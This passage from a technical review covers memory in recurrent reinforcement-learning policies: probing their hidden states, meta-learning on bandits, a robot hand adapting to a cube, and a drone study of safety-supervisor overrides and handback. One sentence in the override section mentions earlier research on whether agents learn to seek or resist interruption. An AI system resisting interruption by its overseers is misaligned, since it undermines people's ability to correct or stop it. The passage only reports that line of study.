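Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later found the plan without probes. The three layers have 96 channels, each with one value for every square. Of these, 59 mark the paths that boxes or the agent will take. The team erased what selected channels carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of solved levels by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. To match that number, they also erased a random 37 of the path channels, which lowered the share by 41.3%. The same kinds of channel appeared in four other networks trained from different random starts.

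In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, agents usually needed about 250 steps to settle into a solution, but only about 50 when they started with the whole recurrent state of an agent that had already settled. The speedup remained when random values replaced everything in that state except a few directions that an earlier analysis had singled out. When random values replaced only those directions, the agents again needed about 250 steps.

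### Reading the state as a value gradient

In continuous control, such as moving a robot's joints, an agent may need less than a full belief. Leeftink and colleagues argue that its hidden state only has to track the value gradient $\lambda$, which describes how much the expected future cost would change with a small change in each part of the world's true state. Suppose the world's state $x$ changes at the rate $f(x) + g(x)u$, where $u$ is the action, and that an action costs $\tfrac{1}{2}u^\top R u$. The best action is then

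$$u = -R^{-1} g(x)^\top \lambda$$

Beliefs that differ in other respects call for the same action if they lead to the same $g(x)^\top\lambda$.

Leeftink and colleagues trained agents to bring an oscillating system to rest while observing only one of its variables. They calculated the optimal trajectories and their value gradients numerically, then fitted linear probes to the agents' hidden states. For comparison, a linear model given the system's true state predicts the gradient with an $R^2$ of 0.870, which is the most a linear probe could achieve on a hidden state that only copied the true state.

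With reward as the only training signal, the LSTM's hidden state gave an $R^2$ of 0.727, compared with 0.870 for the GRU and 0.909 for the best network. The LSTM also tracked the true state least well. When Leeftink and colleagues added a training objective that pushed the hidden state towards the gradient of the agent's value estimates, the LSTM reached 0.932 and the GRU 0.950. The contents of the hidden state depended more on the training objective than on the type of network.

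A score above 0.870 does not show that the state is a value gradient, because the gradient is a nonlinear function of the true state, and any network with 64 nonlinear units may contain features that help a linear probe approximate it. Stronger evidence comes from tests on two simulated humanoid robots. The added objective raised the reward of every type of network tested, and the LSTM gained the most on one of the robots. However, an extra training signal can improve learning in other ways, and the comparison with the optimal gradients was made on the small oscillating system, not on the robots.

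### Controls for claims about memory

A claim that an agent benefits from remembering its observations should hold up under the following controls, several of which Reveron-Fonseca recommends:

- Compare the recurrent agent with a memory-free agent that has about as many weights.
- Give the memory-free agent the time step if episodes have a time limit or the reward depends on time.
- Train a copy of the recurrent agent while resetting its state before every step.
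- Compare any probe of the state with probes of the current observation, the untrained network and shuffled labels.
- Edit the quantity that the probe reads, and compare the effect on the agent's actions with that of random edits of the same size.

A time input can substitute for memory. In Bakker's T-maze, a memory-free agent with a clock could stand still for one step if the sign pointed north and set off at once if it pointed south. It would then reach the junction one step later when the sign pointed north, and could use the time to choose the correct turn. The delay reduces a reward of 4 by 0.1, so the agent could solve a maze in which memory-free agents otherwise have to guess. This strategy is impossible if the maze moves the agent forward automatically.

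Comparisons also need enough training runs. On the XLand-MiniGrid task, Reveron-Fonseca estimates that detecting a true difference of 20 points in success takes three pairs of runs, a difference of 10 points takes 11, and a difference of 5 points takes 43. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of agents that learned the task would take 93 pairs, because whether an agent counts as having learned it depends heavily on chance in the test episodes. When he replayed the saved weights of the 30 LSTM agents with new random draws, that result changed for eight of them. For claims about maps outside the test set, adding runs helps little, and it is better to test on more maps. With 64 test maps, estimating the LSTM's lead on new maps to within 5 points would take 178 pairs, compared with 21 for the same fixed maps.

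## Overrides, resets and adaptation: behaviour that depends on history

A recurrent policy chooses actions based on its recurrent state as well as the current observation, so it can act differently in the same situation after different histories. Fan and Obst (2026), in *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy*, demonstrated this in simulated air hockey. A robot arm that makes 50 decisions per second defends a goal and loses sight of the puck for up to 400 milliseconds. They constructed pairs of shots in which the puck is at the same point when tracking stops but is heading for opposite sides of the goal. The observation doesn't include velocity, so a policy without memory moves the same way for both shots and misses at least one.

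Fan and Obst's trained agent, which carries a recurrent state but is not an LSTM, saved 96.0% of shots with a 400-millisecond blackout. When they erased its state at the moment tracking failed, it saved 50.2%. Erasing the state earlier, while the puck was visible, had no effect, presumably because a few more observations were enough to rebuild it.

### Learning a task with frozen weights

An agent can also use the history to infer which task it faces. If each training episode presents a new task from the same family, the weights have to work for the whole family, and only the recurrent state can adapt to the current task. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning (2026)* calls the change in the weights slow learning and treats the change in the hidden state as a form of fast adaptation.

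The usual test is the bandit, a row of slot machines called arms. Each arm pays 1 with its own fixed, unknown probability, and the agent has a limited number of pulls. If all payout probabilities are equally likely at the start, an arm that has paid $s$ times and failed $f$ times has an expected payout of

$$\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

In a bandit task with a uniform prior on each arm's win rate, an arm with three wins and one loss has an expected value of 0.67 per pull, and an untried arm 0.5. Trying the new arm may still be better if many pulls remain, because it could turn out to win more often. The best decision depends only on each arm's wins and losses and the number of pulls remaining. LSTM cells can count, so a network could keep these totals in its cell state and use them to choose an arm. Its play would then improve during the episode without any change to its weights.

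In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained an LSTM with 48 cells on 20,000 two-armed bandits of 100 pulls each. Its inputs were the last action, the last reward and the number of the current pull, and its state was reset for each new bandit. They froze the weights and tested the agent on 300 new bandits. It lost less reward than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard hand-designed rules, but more than the Gittins index, which is the Bayes-optimal method for this problem. These results average the best five of 100 training settings, which they chose on half of the test bandits and scored on the other half.

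With the reward removed from its inputs, the agent played at chance level. It still received the pull number, so the pull number alone cannot explain its success when it also received the reward.

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) let a GRU's recurrent state persist across several episodes of the same task and cleared it only when the task changed. The table gives the average total reward on bandits, where each pull counts as one episode.

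| Arms | Pulls | Random choice | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | Trained GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 49.9 | 74.7 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 5 | 500 | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network matched the Gittins index over 100 pulls but earned clearly less with 50 arms and 500 pulls. Duan and colleagues then trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index, and it earned as much reward as the index. Its memory could therefore support a better strategy than the one it had learned from rewards.

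A similar pattern appeared in small random worlds with ten states and five actions. Over 10 episodes the GRU agent earned 156.2, against 150.2 for the best hand-designed method. Over 100 episodes it earned less than the best hand-designed method, 1,913.7 against 1,973.9.

### How close this comes to the best possible learner

In theory, this kind of training should produce a Bayes-optimal agent. Training maximises the average reward over tasks $\theta$ drawn from a distribution $p$:

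$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t \;\Big|\; \theta, \pi\Big]$$

After each history, the policy that maximises this average picks the action that is best on average over the tasks that could have produced that history, weighted by their probability given that history. A Bayes-optimal agent with prior $p$ does the same. The distribution of training tasks therefore acts as the agent's prior, and the argument does not cover tasks that $p$ leaves out.

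In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) checked the prediction on 14 small tasks with known optimal solutions. Ten required predicting the next item in a random sequence and four were two-armed bandits, all with episodes of 20 steps. The LSTMs behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents, and in the examples shown they still did up to step 30.

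The internal states of the LSTM and the optimal agent matched less well. Mikulik and colleagues trained a small network to translate one agent's states into the other's, then checked whether the translated states led to the same outputs. Translating from the LSTM to the optimal agent worked well, but translating the other way sometimes did not. They suspect that the LSTM has different states for some histories that the optimal agent represents with a single state. For a coin of unknown bias, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads call for the same prediction, but may leave an LSTM in different states. Training does not penalise this as long as the outputs agree.

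Larger gaps appear when the agent has to seek information. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, compared a plain recurrent agent with one whose memory learned to predict the next observation and reward. Both came close to the optimum on bandits and on easier versions of the tiger problem. Only the predictive agent came close when the tiger moved and listening was least reliable.

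Another of their tasks had ten ordinary arms, one of which paid 5 and the others 1. An eleventh arm paid at most 1, but its payout identified the best arm, so 0.3 meant that arm 3 was the best. The plain agent learned to pull the eleventh arm first but did not use the information consistently.

Kuo and colleagues also trained agents on a moving-tiger task in which listening was 70% reliable, then moved them to a version in which it was 80% reliable. The predictive agent earned −15.9, close to the optimum, and the plain agent earned −25.6. The plain agent had already fallen short of the optimum at 70%, so its low score at 80% may be due as much to what it failed to learn in training as to poor adaptation to the change.

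### A robot hand that loses its memory

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand (2019)* describes an OpenAI policy with a 1,024-cell LSTM that manipulates a cube in a robot hand. OpenAI trained it only in simulation, varying properties such as the cube's size, friction and gravity, and widened their ranges as the policy improved. No single way of moving the fingers suits all these conditions, so the policy has to learn how the current cube and hand behave.

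To test this, the researchers ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand flipped the cube up to 50 times, but they did not repeat the test on the real hand. Without any disturbance, the time per flip fell by about 1.6 seconds from the first flip and settled at about 4 seconds. They averaged times only over trials that reached 50 flips, because otherwise the hardest conditions would drop out and make any policy appear to improve.

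In one set of trials, the LSTM's state was reset after the 10th and 30th flips. The time per flip rose sharply, then fell again as the policy gathered new information. Because the cube was already well placed in the hand, the rise was much smaller than the delay at the first flip, and failures stayed close to zero. Part of the slow start in an ordinary trial therefore comes from the cube's initial position rather than from learning, so the rise after a reset is a better measure of the memory's contribution.

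In other trials, the researchers kept the recurrent state and changed the physics instead. The policy then failed more often than after a reset. They suggest that it chose actions suited to the old conditions. Outdated memory may therefore be worse than none, though the two disturbances differ in more than the memory.

They also disabled one joint partway through. Failures jumped and then declined, but the policy never did quite as well as in trials where the joint was broken from the start. It may have formed an early estimate of the hand that later evidence did not fully replace. It may also have had less time to learn, since the comparison trials gave it at least ten more flips with the broken joint.

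A reset also erases any count of elapsed steps, which the clock audit showed can matter a great deal, so these results alone do not prove that the state described the cube. Probes of the state give better evidence. Their accuracy in predicting whether the cube was larger or smaller than average started at chance and rose above 80% during the trial, which a count of elapsed steps could not explain. For the cube's mass, accuracy reached only 50 to 60%.

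The same kind of adaptation has worked on real machines. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion (2025)*, a review, cites an LSTM policy that ran on the two-legged robot Cassie without real-world training. *RAPTOR (2025)* condensed 1,000 memory-free teacher policies into one policy that uses its history to adapt to unfamiliar quadrotors, and tested it on various real ones.

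### A supervisor takes over

The ability to adapt depends on the recurrent state receiving a history that the network can interpret, and an external safety system can break this condition. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Christopher Conrad and colleagues studied how well a drone flies after its pilot or collision-avoidance system takes control for a second or two and then hands it back. Earlier research on interruption was mostly about whether an agent learns to seek or resist being interrupted.

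The simulated drone crosses a flat area of 20 by 20 metres at 1.5 metres per second, and the policy controls only how fast it turns. Ten other aircraft move at 0.5 metres per second and change heading at random. The drone receives the positions of at most three of them, with delays and gaps. It receives the direction to its destination for five steps of 0.1 seconds, then not for the next 40 steps. An agent without memory succeeded about 10% of the time with only three other aircraft, while an agent with a 64-cell LSTM mastered the task with ten.

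During an override, the LSTM keeps updating its state from each new observation. The policy still proposes a turn at each step, but the drone executes the supervisor's turn, which determines what the drone observes next. The observations include the drone's turns but do not indicate that someone else chose them. By handback, the LSTM has updated its state on 10 or 20 steps of a flight that the policy would not have flown.

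All the agents, including the plain LSTM, encountered overrides during training, and the share of interrupted episodes rose to half. Unfamiliarity with overrides therefore cannot fully explain the problems that follow.

Conrad and colleagues ran 500 pairs of flights per setting. Both flights in a pair had the same starting position and the same random seed for the traffic. The policy flew the whole reference flight, while a supervisor took over for part of the interrupted flight, starting at step 100 or 140. The researchers excluded pairs with a collision during the override or within 15 steps of handback, since the supervisor might have caused it. With the plain LSTM, 15% of pairs had a collision only in the interrupted flight, and in 23% the interrupted flight failed while the reference flight succeeded.

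These counts include some collisions due to chance, because once two flights diverge, either may meet traffic that the other avoids. If two unrelated flights each had a 20% chance of colliding, the interrupted flight alone would collide in $0.2 \times 0.8 = 16\%$ of pairs, even if overrides did no harm. Paired flights share much of their traffic, so chance should have a smaller effect here, but the raw counts still overstate the harm from overrides.

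The supervisor's behaviour mattered. The least harmful one knew the true position of every aircraft and steered towards the goal. The most harmful steered away from the goal and towards traffic, and cost 25% of missions after a 10-step override and 30% after 20 steps. The longest unbroken stretch mattered more than the total:

| Overrides | Total steps under supervisor | Missions lost |
|---|---|---|
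| Four of 5 steps | 20 | about 30% |
| Two of 10 steps | 20 | about 37% |
| One of 20 steps | 20 | about 48% |
| Three of 10 steps | 30 | about 35% |

An override changes both the drone's position and its memory, and either could cause the later collisions. To separate these effects, Conrad and colleagues copied the LSTM's hidden and cell states from the interrupted flight at handback into the reference flight at the same moment. The drone was still where its own policy had flown it and had the same current observation, so only its memory had changed. Collisions after that point rose by 4.6%.

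The memory alone can therefore cause harm, but the size of the effect is unclear. The 4.6% increase is substantial next to a rate of 15% if it means percentage points, but slight if it is relative. The transplanted state also describes a flight path that this drone did not take, and some of the added collisions may come from that mismatch. In a real handback, the memory and the position would match. Conrad and colleagues conclude that the altered flight path and the altered memory both contribute.

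They also probed the hidden state for quantities such as the positions of the drone and other aircraft. After an override, the probes recovered less, especially about the past, which new observations cannot replace. The share of lost missions rose from 39% in the quarter of flights where the probes were least affected to 54% in the quarter where they were most affected. This relationship held after they controlled for displacement, heading error and distance to the nearest aircraft. It is still a correlation, and the hidden state may retain information that linear probes cannot recover.

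When Conrad and colleagues gave the interrupted and reference networks identical observations after handback, the difference between their states kept shrinking, as Miller and Hardt's theory of stable networks predicts. In actual flights, the difference shrank much less. Conrad and colleagues hypothesise that it lasts because of a feedback loop in which the changed memory alters the drone's turns, the turns alter what it sees next, and the new observations alter the memory again. Their measurements support this hypothesis but do not isolate the loop. The carried cell content contributed more to the difference in commands than the gates or the candidate values did.

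Other recurrent policies recover from disturbances in the full loop. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, simple recurrent networks, GRUs and the state-space model Mamba settled into cycles when they solved the same maze or game level repeatedly, and returned to the cycle after a small push to the hidden state or the agent's position. The tasks probably explain the difference. An agent that repeats a level receives nearly the same observations each time, which pull its state back into place, while the drone makes a single trip through traffic that never repeats.

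### Telling the network about the override

Conrad and colleagues redesigned the policy to receive two additional inputs, which were the turn it had proposed at the previous step and a flag showing whether a supervisor had replaced it. They tried three ways of using them:

- The dual-feature network encodes the new inputs separately and feeds them into the same LSTM as the observations.
- The dual-memory network gives them an LSTM of their own and combines the two memories just before choosing an action.
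- The gated network uses them to scale and shift the encoded observations before these enter the LSTM.

Steps under a supervisor no longer counted towards evaluating the policy's own actions, because the policy had not made the turn that produced the reward. The plain LSTM was trained under the same conditions but without the new inputs.

| Test | Plain LSTM | Redesigned networks |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled overrides: collisions after handback | 15% | 4–6% |
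| Scheduled overrides: missions lost | 23% | 7–14% |
| Overrides more likely as traffic gets close: missions lost | 47% | 24–38% |
| Human operator: missions lost | 65% | 21–25% |

With scheduled overrides, the strongest design cut collisions after handback by 74% and mission losses by 69%. None of the designs flew worse than the plain LSTM when nobody intervened. The gains were less consistent when a supervisor always stepped in near other traffic. In that setting, the dual-feature network lost 24% of missions and the gated network 29%, while the dual-memory network lost about 47%, hardly better than the plain LSTM.

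The dual-feature network changes an ordinary LSTM the least, and it was among the best. The added information may therefore matter more than the added structure. Training a plain LSTM with the same two inputs, fed through its existing input layer, would test this.

The evidence comes from a simplified two-dimensional simulation with few training runs. The human test used one operator and 40 flights per network.

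### What a reset costs

In the drone study, resetting the recurrent state at handback made collisions more frequent, even though it removed everything the network had recorded under the supervisor. Freezing or masking the observations during the override did not reliably help either.

One possible reason is the schedule of the destination signal. After a reset, the drone may have to wait up to 40 steps to see the direction to its destination again. It covers six metres in that time, nearly a third of the width of the area. The reset also discards the tracks of any aircraft that are now hidden.

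The harm from a reset depends on how soon the agent can get the lost information back. In the simulated hand, every flip gives new evidence about the cube, so the policy recovered within a few flips. *Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control (2025)* reports a similar recovery in simulated robots of different shapes. The robots moved poorly while their hidden state was held at zero for the first 100 steps, but they regained their usual reward per step once the network could use its memory. In the T-maze, the sign never reappears, so after a reset in the corridor the agent can only guess which way to turn.

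Repeated resets can make a recurrent policy perform worse than one that never had a memory. *DRAM (2026)* added a recurrent memory to a robot manipulation policy, which raised its success rate on ten simulated tasks from 96.0% to 99.0%. Resetting the memory every 8, 32 or 128 frames cut the success rate to between 73% and 76%, and resetting it every 256 frames cut it to 91.3%. The rest of the network had apparently come to depend on the memory's content.

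For the same reason, erasing a trained agent's state exaggerates how much the task needs memory. In *MemJev (2026)*, a robot policy with a recurrent visual memory succeeded in 57.3% of 800 test episodes. Rebuilding its state before every decision from only the last eight frames cut this to 26.8%, but a version trained without the recurrent memory reached 38.2%. Only the 19-point difference between the two trained versions measures what the memory added. The other 11 points were lost because the network had learned to use the component that was removed.

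*MemJev* also reports an experiment that replaced the state before each decision with one from the same point in a different episode of the same task. Success was 36.6%, worse than with the correct history but better than with only eight frames. A state from another episode may still contain useful general information, such as how far the task has progressed. *RecastVLA (2026)* likewise concludes that the benefit of carrying over an adapted state depends on its source.

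Resets can also help. In the 4,000-step runs described earlier, clearing the memory before each attempt allowed a transformer to recover after old summaries had accumulated.

### Testing a policy whose behaviour depends on its past

The air-hockey pairs show that a recurrent policy cannot be judged from single observations. Presenting an observation to a freshly reset network tests only one of the histories that could precede it. This implies, though none of these studies tested it, that a useful test case must specify a history. Testers can collect recurrent states from real runs and start new tests from them, as *MemJev* did with its swapped states, as long as each state fits the situation being tested. The drone transplant used a deliberate mismatch to find a cause, so its collision rate is a poor estimate of the risk in ordinary flight.

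Tests that always begin with an empty state and end early can miss problems that appear later. Some simulated agents broke down when they ran for longer than in training. In *MemJev*, a policy whose state stopped updating during execution matched the full version for 12 seconds and then fell behind. Starting from an empty state can also make a policy look worse than it is. The simulated hand was most likely to fail in its first few flips, before its state contained much about the cube. No study here followed a deployed LSTM for days or weeks, so any claim about slow changes over such periods is an inference.

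Testing a policy and its supervisor separately does not show what happens when the supervisor hands control back. In the drone study, even helpful supervisors turned some successful flights into failures, though the study covered only one simulated task and one type of recurrent policy. Conrad and colleagues expect other policies that depend on history to have the same weakness, but they did not test any. A handback test needs overrides of several lengths, at different points in a run, with at least one supervisor that was not used in training. It should also count the pairs in which the override helped, and subtract them from those in which it did harm to get the net effect.

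Whether to reset the network's memory after an override still has to be tested on each system. Losing context caused problems in the drone and manipulation studies, and keeping outdated context caused problems in the long runs. Comparing these tasks suggests that a reset helps when the lost information soon returns and the old information has become misleading, but no experiment has varied these two factors separately. In the drone study, signalling to the network that someone else had been flying worked better than erasing its memory.

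An investigator who wants to reproduce a failure needs the recurrent state as well as the last observation. With fixed weights, an LSTM's state depends only on its starting value and its inputs, so a complete log of inputs since the last reset is enough to reconstruct it. Saving the state at regular intervals lets the investigator replay much less of the log. For the drone's 64-cell policy, each saved state is only 128 numbers.
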